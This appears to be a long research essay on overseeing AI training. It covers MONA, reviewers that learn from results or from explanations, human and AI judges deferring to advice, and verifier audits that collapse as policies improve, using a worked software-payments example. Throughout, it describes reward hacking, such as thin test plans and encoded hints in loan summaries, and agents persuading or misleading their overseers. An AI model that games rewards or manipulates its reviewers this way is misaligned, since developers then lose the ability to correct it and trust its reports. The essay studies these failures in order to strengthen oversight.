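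The reviewer needs examples of thin test plans to learn that they have a high pass rate, and a model that never wrote any would not supply them. But reinforcement learning depends on trying alternatives, and the reviewer would learn this from even a few thin plans a week.

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about capability that show where this process leads. First, if the approval equals the expected later reward under the best possible policy, MONA learns a policy that is optimal for that reward. If the measured reward contains a loophole, that policy will use it. Second, if the approval comes from the expected later reward of any fixed policy, MONA learns a policy at least as good as that one by the same measure. A reviewer that learned each new policy's results exactly would repeat this improvement in every round. This is *policy iteration*, a standard way to solve the long-range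 problem that MONA was meant to leave unsolved.

The theorem about control incentives would still hold throughout. The diagram has no arrow from later results to the current approval, because the reviewer has not seen how this task will end. But the reviewer has learned how such tasks usually end, so an agent that maximises the reviewer's approval behaves as if it were maximising the later results.

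A co-trained reviewer could also pass on hacks that the frozen decision-maker could not. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues gave the ordinary agent's summaries to a frozen model and compared its score with the agent's own. The agent's advantage was small at first, so its early hack mostly exploited how any reader would react to the tone. The advantage later grew to about half of the agent's score because the agent had learned to decode its own hints. A reviewer trained on the current agent's results would learn to reward both kinds of hint.

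It could do so without learning that the hints concerned nationality, just by noticing that strongly worded summaries led to higher scores than neutral ones. In conversation with Lindner, Filan called this partial knowledge the dangerous kind. An overseer that foresees the high reward but not the method approves the hack, whereas one that does not foresee the reward will not approve the preparation for it, and one that sees how the agent will get the reward can object. Lindner agreed that a prediction market could end up in this position, but he thought it unlikely for a person imagining the future. A model trained to predict results is much more like the market than like that person.

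Filan also described a 2020 objection from Richard Ngo that applies even to an overseer that only imagines outcomes. A person reading the first paragraph of a book might picture it selling well and approve, without realising that the finished book would be propaganda. Lindner replied that such a strategy might be optimal under this training, but that training would be unlikely to find it unless the agent was already planning to deceive. This reply is weaker when the overseer learns from results, because each small step towards such a strategy can raise approval a little.

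If the company instead trained its reviewer on whether the program really worked, thorough tests would stay 0.30 ahead of thin ones however much the reviewer learned. Independent labels therefore solve the problem in this example. They are harder to get for long tasks, where the agent has many chances to influence the evidence people later use to judge the result.

One follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), trained the approver, although not alongside the agent. It replaced the exact approval in the grid environment with the difference between two classifiers' estimates, one of the chance of the intended behaviour and the other of the chance of a hack.

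| Method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data released with the original code. The learned approver never led to a hack, but the agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The agent seldom completed the task, which Heath attributes to too little training, so it had little chance to learn how to cheat. The classifiers also learned from examples in which hacks were labelled. A company that could label its data this way would have less need for MONA, which is meant for hacks that nobody has recognised.

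### A reviewer that learns from explanations

The company could avoid using results and have the model explain each step before the reviewer rates it. This directly addresses the informed oversight problem, since the model may know something about its test plan that the reviewer does not. Farquhar and colleagues allow such explanations but warn that they can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

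Suppose the reviewer rates a thin plan 0.50 without an explanation. The model samples several explanations, and the most persuasive one, that a short set of tests runs faster and covers the reported fault, raises the rating to 0.85. The explanation adds 0.35, while switching to a thorough plan would add only 0.30, so training favours the explanation. Because the model writes the explanation and receives the reward in the same step, short-sighted optimisation does not prevent this.

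This can happen with a frozen reviewer. If the company also trains the reviewer on ratings by engineers who read the same explanations, persuasion affects the labels too, as it can when engineers label finished changes. If the engineers rate the plan without the explanation, their ratings can teach the reviewer to discount the model's argument, but the engineers may miss a sound reason that appears only in the explanation.

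MONA still offers some protection against a slower kind of manipulation, because the model is not rewarded at an early step for making the reviewer easier to persuade at a later one. But the reviewer is later trained on the model's explanations, and it may grow more lenient as a result, even if the model never aimed for that.

Lindner argues for accepting the remaining risk because an agent has fewer ways to mislead its overseer in one step than in ten. The company could therefore have the reviewer rate smaller steps, such as one test at a time. But very small steps may be hard to rate without knowing the plan they belong to, and the reviewer would have to get that plan from the model.

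### What a reviewer gives up by not learning

A reviewer that never learns will keep rating the random-payments plan at 0.40. The company's programs will then work 60% of the time, instead of the 85% the model could have reached. Farquhar and colleagues accept this kind of loss. Their example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not learn such a move, because its overseer would not see its point.

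Filan doubts that the loss would be so large in Go. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, but they did not dismiss it, and players can often see why an odd opening move works by looking ten moves ahead in a game of about 200. Filan suggests training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses that level. Lindner expects agents trained this way to surpass their overseers, because recognising a good idea is easier than having one. As a supervisor, he often approves research proposals that he would not have thought of himself. Neither measures how much performance a developer would lose.

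Whether the overseer should learn from the agent or from outcomes depends on the task. Go has an exact score, so learning from results is safe, and avoiding it only lowers performance. In the payment system, the score can be wrong, and not learning from results prevents tests that check too little. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of that time because they expected developers to notice reward hacking and correct it. They proposed it for agents whose hacks people would not detect.

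The company cannot tell from its pass rates which case it faces, because the pass rates for thin tests and random payments both exceed the reviewer's ratings by 0.45. Farquhar and colleagues write that when a strategy earns a high reward but nobody understands it, either the agent has found a good strategy that people had never discovered, or it has reached a situation in which the reward is wrong. Training on the pass rates would raise both ratings, and thin tests would still be rated highest. If the company trained on independent tests of the finished programs instead, random payments would overtake thorough tests in the fifth week, by 0.70 to 0.67. But the reviewer would then be approving a plan because it had worked, and would have no protection against a plan whose harm those tests could not detect.

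The company could keep improving its reviewer without using results or explanations as labels. Engineers could rate a fresh sample of steps each week without knowing how the tasks had ended, and spend days on the difficult steps. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that whole research teams could supply approval this way, because the ratings do not have to keep pace with the agent. The company would still have to stop the reviewer from learning to approve every step once most steps were good.

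The engineers could then use results to choose which plans to investigate. When a plan does much better than its rating suggested, they could find out why before changing the reviewer's training data. They would find that random payments expose real faults and that thin tests hide them. This restores some pressure from outcomes, because a successful hack is reviewed again and might pass if its explanation seems innocent enough. And if the engineers cannot work out why a plan succeeds, they have to leave its rating low, even though it may be the best plan the model has found.

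## Whether deferring to better advice is a loss, and how to measure it

The engineers may not see why a plan works even when the large model has the information that explains it. A reviewer that relies only on its own check then ignores the better-informed source, and the company could fairly ask why it should want such a reviewer.

### The case for deferring

When the policy is right 90% of the time and the reviewer's check is 70% accurate, the check flags 34 changes in every 100, and 27 of those are right. A company that used the check to decide what to release would block almost four good changes for every faulty one. The check would also produce worse labels for training another model, since 30% of them would be wrong, compared with 10% if the reviewer deferred to the policy.

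Assisted oversight also aims to draw out the stronger model's knowledge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that good assistance should let a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. A judge that believes only what it can confirm gives up much of that benefit.

People who judge for themselves can do worse than people who defer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned a language model and could change their answers. They knew the model was usually right, and it was right on three of their four questions. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but copying the model every time would have scored 75%.

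An overseer can also defer selectively. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI rater judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI rater could search the web and was right 87.7% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 80.6%. The researchers sampled the AI's verdict 50 times and used the level of agreement among the samples as a measure of its confidence. They took the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and the people's verdict otherwise, which raised accuracy to 89.3%. People decided 280 of the sentences, and on those they were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

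The best arrangement deferred to the AI on 85% of the sentences. It depended on fairly reliable confidence scores, and Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result.

There is also evidence that a stronger model's knowledge can improve a weak supervisor. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang and colleagues (2025) had two copies of Qwen-14B argue for three turns about whether an answer was correct. They trained the smaller Qwen-7B on the questions, the debates and the true labels. This weak supervisor then labelled new questions, and they trained a Qwen-14B student on its labels. The table gives accuracy on four tasks.

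| Task | Weak supervisor without debate | Student, ordinary weak labels | Student, debate-assisted labels | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Reading, yes or no (BoolQ) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| Reading and common sense (CosmosQA) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| Human preferences (AnthropicHH) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

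Students trained on debate-assisted labels closed 57% to 77% of the gap between the weak supervisor and a student trained on true labels, compared with 30% to 51% for students trained on ordinary weak labels. However, the gaps are only two to four points, and the result on the last task is weak evidence because even true labels left the student near chance. Most of the gain came from averaging four supervisors trained on different debates. A single supervisor improved its student by at most 0.2 points over ordinary labels. When one consultant replaced the two debaters, the student did about as well as with ordinary labels.

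These results are better evidence for using a stronger model's knowledge than for deferring to it. Half of the answers were wrong, and one debater always defended the answer while the other attacked it. A supervisor that always trusted the same debater would have been right half the time. To do better, it had to learn which arguments were sound.

The weaker model could instead leave the decision to the stronger one. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model criticises an answer and the strong model revises it. Qwen3-1.7B solved only 24 of 60 competition problems, but its critiques raised Qwen3-8B from 43 correct answers to 45. On instructions that a program can check, another weak critic raised a stronger model's score from 61.6% to 72.1%. The comparison did not include a strong model revising without a critique, so some of the gain may come from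 the second attempt.

Misleading critiques reduced the benefit, so when Jin and colleagues trained the strong model, they kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. The weak model no longer had to judge the answers, but the developer still needed independent labels to check them.

### Verdicts on work the policy has yet to produce

The case for deference is strongest when the verdicts cannot change the work being judged. In Lang and colleagues' experiment, the student learned from labels on a fixed set of answers, so accuracy was a reasonable measure of the labels' quality. In reinforcement learning, a policy instead learns from the difference between the verdicts on its better and worse attempts, including kinds of attempt that are rare today.

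A reviewer that accepts everything labels 90% of today's changes correctly. It would also accept worse changes later, so the large model is not penalized for writing them.

Recchia and colleagues' results show that a less accurate judge can have a larger reward gap. Their published counts imply that participants ended up agreeing with about 82% of the model's right answers and 62% of its wrong ones, a gap of 0.20. Always agreeing with the model would have been four percentage points more accurate, but the gap would have been zero. The participants' less accurate verdicts would therefore have been more useful for training the model.

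### People who rate with AI help

A judge that used advice well would gain when the advice was right and lose nothing when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues looked for a form of help that had this effect. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI rater's work. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence.

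The table shows how often raters were right when the AI was right and when it was wrong. In the last column, the output under review is the AI's verdict, so the gap is roughly how often raters agreed with right verdicts minus how often they agreed with wrong ones.

| What raters saw | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.33 |
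| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 0.43 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 0.31 |

The 45% follows from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8% and is not itself a published figure. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict became much more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Overall, they were slightly more accurate than raters without help, but the gap was no better. Raters who saw only evidence became more accurate when the AI was right and no less accurate when it was wrong.

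This over-reliance occurred even though every version of the assistant warned raters that it could be misleading. A bonus for accurate ratings did not reduce it. Showing raters two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts did prevent it, but accuracy was no higher than without help, and raters may have ignored the long text.

When people using the evidence rated the low-confidence sentences and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because earlier participants could take part again. In a later round, the raters' unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped these practised raters on the low-confidence sentences, and seeing the AI's verdict with its reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. Advice worth following at one stage can therefore become harmful as the judge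 improves.

Putting more effort into checking does not reliably stop people from trusting wrong answers. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who checked a model's answers through online research became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. Research reviewed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) found that experienced developers assumed a coding agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. The company's engineers could also accept faulty code if their tests check too little.

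Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people and models alone. On factual questions, people who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. This suggests that many succeeded by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. A team can beat both of its members this way even if the person can't spot the model's errors, but the advantage shrinks as the model learns what the person knows.

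### Why plain accuracy misleads

A judge's accuracy depends on how well it tells right work from wrong and on how strict it is. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using signal detection theory. *Sensitivity* measures how different right and wrong work look to the judge. The *criterion* is how much evidence of a fault the judge needs before rejecting the work.

In this example, which uses made-up figures, 90% of the changes are right. The first three reviewers below have the same sensitivity and differ only in their criterion.

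| Reviewer | Accepts right work | Accepts wrong work | Accuracy | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 28% | 5% | 35% | 0.23 |
| Balanced | 70% | 30% | 70% | 0.40 |
| Lenient | 95% | 72% | 88% | 0.23 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0.00 |

The reviewer that accepts everything has the highest accuracy, and the lenient reviewer scores far higher than the strict one, although their gaps are equal. A developer therefore needs tests that show how a judge handles wrong work and whether the advice is driving its verdicts.

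### Hiding and reversing the advice

The company could hide the large model's explanations and see whether the reviewer is still about 70% accurate. A large drop might mean that the reviewer has lost the ability to check, or that the explanations contained useful evidence, such as a test it could run. Jain and colleagues' unassisted groups help distinguish these cases, because they show what people can do alone and how much the evidence adds.

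A reviewer can pass this test and still defer whenever it sees advice. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found this behaviour in AI judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. They ran each judge three times on a completed task whose true result they knew, and took the majority verdict. They then ran it three more times with a note claiming, without evidence, that a domain expert had already reached the opposite conclusion.

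Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note led judges to reverse up to 40% of correct verdicts. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, then failed the work because the note said that requirements were unmet. In between two thirds and three quarters of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge had likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note, according to a panel of models that compared the runs. These two judges were also more likely to reverse a correct verdict when they investigated for longer.

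On four of the five sets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did. The reverse was true on the set of software repairs, which is the closest match to the company's task. This matters because the company's large model always claims success.

A reviewer that ignores all advice would pass a test that only reverses the advice, so Brown and colleagues also counted the wrong verdicts that the note corrected. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the note overturned 18% of correct verdicts and corrected 30% of wrong ones. Telling the judge not to defer to earlier reviews cut these figures to 5% and 12%, removing much of the help along with the harm. Only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should let a judge see advice but teach it to believe a claim only when its own investigation confirms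 it.

The protocol in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies a stricter rule. Acceptance depends only on which checks a claim passes, so persuasion cannot change the verdict. Each check has a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is 20% and three checks are independent, a false claim passes all three less than 1% of the time. However, the judge must be able to carry out the checks.

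The note used by Brown and colleagues also differs from the advice a policy gives during training, because it was a bare claim of authority that nobody had optimised to persuade the judge. A policy could learn to give more convincing reasons, so a low reversal rate on such notes does not show that the judge would resist the policy.

### Planting errors and counting overrulings

A developer can also plant errors and count how many the judge accepts. Chen and colleagues had five models judge restaurant recommendations. Some recommendations met all the customer's requirements, and others broke exactly one. The judge always had a customer review that revealed the error. The researchers varied how thoroughly the recommending assistant claimed to have checked its work. At one extreme it gave no account of its checks, and at the other it gave a detailed account in which it falsely claimed to have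 verified the broken requirement.

Across 4,551 verdicts, the judges caught over 99% of the planted errors, however detailed the accounts they read. But longer accounts made some judges reject more correct work. The most susceptible judge went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct work to rejecting 96%. Assuming it caught nearly every error, as the judges did on average, its reward gap fell from about 0.42 to 0.04. A test that used only planted errors would have missed this failure.

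Wrongful rejections happened partly because judges could not tell which restaurant each review described. Labelling the reviews reduced these rejections but did not eliminate them in the susceptible judges. The three open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) showed most of the effect, and the two Claude models barely changed.

Planted errors also test a judge only on the kinds of error the developer thought of. These judges could see the evidence against every bad recommendation, but a policy in training may learn to make errors that leave no such evidence. Catching a recommendation that breaks a price limit is therefore only weak evidence that a judge would catch a hidden fault in a payment system.

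The company could also record how often its reviewer was right to overrule the large model. This shows whether the reviewer's rejections are based on real faults, but a useful reviewer can score poorly on it. A reviewer that follows its 70% check is right in only 7 of every 34 overrulings, or about 21%, and still has a reward gap of 0.40. It could raise its score by overruling only on the most obvious faults, but it would then stop fewer faults overall. The company should therefore also count the faults the reviewer lets through.

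An overseer can correctly overrule a model by luck. The counts of Recchia and colleagues imply that about 41% of their participants' overrulings were right. They examined the 72 conversations in which a participant was right and the model's original answer was wrong. In 40, the participant had exposed a contradiction, combined several of the model's replies to reach the answer, or both. In 20 others, the model had supported the right answer this time, and in six the participant had learned nothing useful. A model trained to stay consistent would remove some of these opportunities to correct it.

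The reward gap on saved outputs from earlier policies shows how the reviewer scores work that is worse in familiar ways. Outputs from later policies show whether it can detect newer errors, but these exist only after further training, so the company could save each week's reviewer and test it on the following weeks' changes. The company should expect some decline, since Elasky and colleagues cite an experiment with four oversight games in which every protocol succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Both tests need independent labels, and the reviewer may recognise an old model's style instead of its mistakes.

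### A score that falls because the policy improves

Testing only on the latest policy's outputs can make a good verifier seem to have got worse. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, call this *on-policy audit collapse*. It occurs when a verifier checks one requirement but the developer measures it against the success of the whole task.

Suppose a good change must fix the fault and never charge a customer twice. The company has a small verifier that checks only for double charging. The company measures the verifier by its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen successful change higher than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

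Some failed changes charge customers twice. Others avoid double charging but do not fix the fault. Let m be the share of failed changes in this other group. Let A_own be the AUC when successes are compared with changes that charge twice, and A_cross the AUC when successes are compared with changes that only fail to fix the fault. The overall audit score is

audit score = (1 − m) × A_own + m × A_cross

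The verifier's job is to make A_own high. It has little basis for telling apart the changes behind A_cross, since none of them charges anyone twice. If A_own = 0.95 and A_cross = 0.55, the audit score at m = 0.2 is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.87. If the large model then learns to avoid double charging and m rises to 0.9, the score falls to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.59, even though the verifier has not changed.

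At m = 0.2, a score of 0.87 implies that A_own is at least 0.84, but at m = 0.9, a score of 0.59 is compatible with any value of A_own from 0 to 1. Cieślak and Łubiński prove that the score gives no information about A_own once m is at least as large as both the score and one minus the score.

They observed the collapse in a model that designs engines. Training raised the share of feasible designs from 26% to 87%, while the feasibility verifier's audit score fell from 0.80 to 0.51. In later tests that directly compared successful designs with infeasible ones, the verifiers still scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Even a perfect feasibility checker's audit score would have fallen from 0.83 to 0.52, because it gives every feasible design the same score whether or not the design succeeds.

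The audit can also favour a worse verifier. Suppose a rival has an A_own of only 0.80 but an A_cross of 0.70, because it has learned some signs of whether a change fixes the fault. At m = 0.2 it scores 0.78, below the original's 0.87. Above m = 0.5 the rival scores higher, and at m = 0.9 it scores 0.71 to the original's 0.59. A company that chose by this score would then replace its verifier with one that was worse at catching double charges.

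### How retraining damages the verifier

A company that saw the score fall to 0.59 might retrain the verifier on the latest changes. If it labelled each change by whether the whole task succeeded, it would teach the verifier that many changes with no double charging were bad. Even if it labelled double charging correctly, the latest changes might include too few double charges for the verifier to learn the difference.

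Cieślak and Łubiński tested both problems on programs that process heart recordings under limits on time and memory. They trained verifiers to recognise programs within the limits, then retrained them on outputs from policies that had learned to respect those limits. The table shows how well the verifiers could still separate acceptable from unacceptable programs from the original policies, again measured by AUC. Llama and Phi are the policies' underlying models, and each verifier was either a small neural network or a set of decision trees.

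| Retraining data | Llama, network | Llama, trees | Phi, network | Phi, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New outputs, labelled by overall success | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| New outputs, labelled by the limits alone | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| New and original outputs, labelled by the limits alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Retraining on overall success damaged every verifier, and the damage carried over to programs written by a third model, Gemma. When the damaged verifiers later helped choose one program from 16, the chosen program broke the limits 1 to 6 percentage points more often. The audit score that would have prompted the retraining rose in only two of the four cases.

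Correct labels prevented most of the damage, but not the damage to the decision trees in the Llama case. Adding outputs from the original policy, including its failures, preserved all four verifiers. A separate experiment on short texts suggests that the failures matter more than the extra data. With only eight relevant failures, a verifier scored 0.545. Adding 80 random examples raised this to 0.550, while adding 80 relevant failures raised it to 0.606.

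The company should therefore keep old double-charging changes in both the verifier's test set and its training data, and test the verifier on them directly. To collect 50 new ones, the company would have to sort about 63 failed changes at m = 0.2 and about 500 at m = 0.9. In some of the trained policies that Cieślak and Łubiński studied, no such failures remained in the groups of outputs they could evaluate.

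Old failures are an imperfect substitute for new ones. In one test on unfamiliar data, A_own itself fell from 0.965 to 0.821, so a verifier that recognises last year's double charges may miss a new kind. The retraining experiments also used small verifiers and a requirement that a program can measure exactly. Cieślak and Łubiński did not retrain a large language model as a verifier or train a policy against the damaged verifiers.

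The company's main reviewer judges whole changes, so the formula does not apply to its overall score. But the same shortage of failures affects the reviewer's tests, so they also need a saved set of wrong changes.
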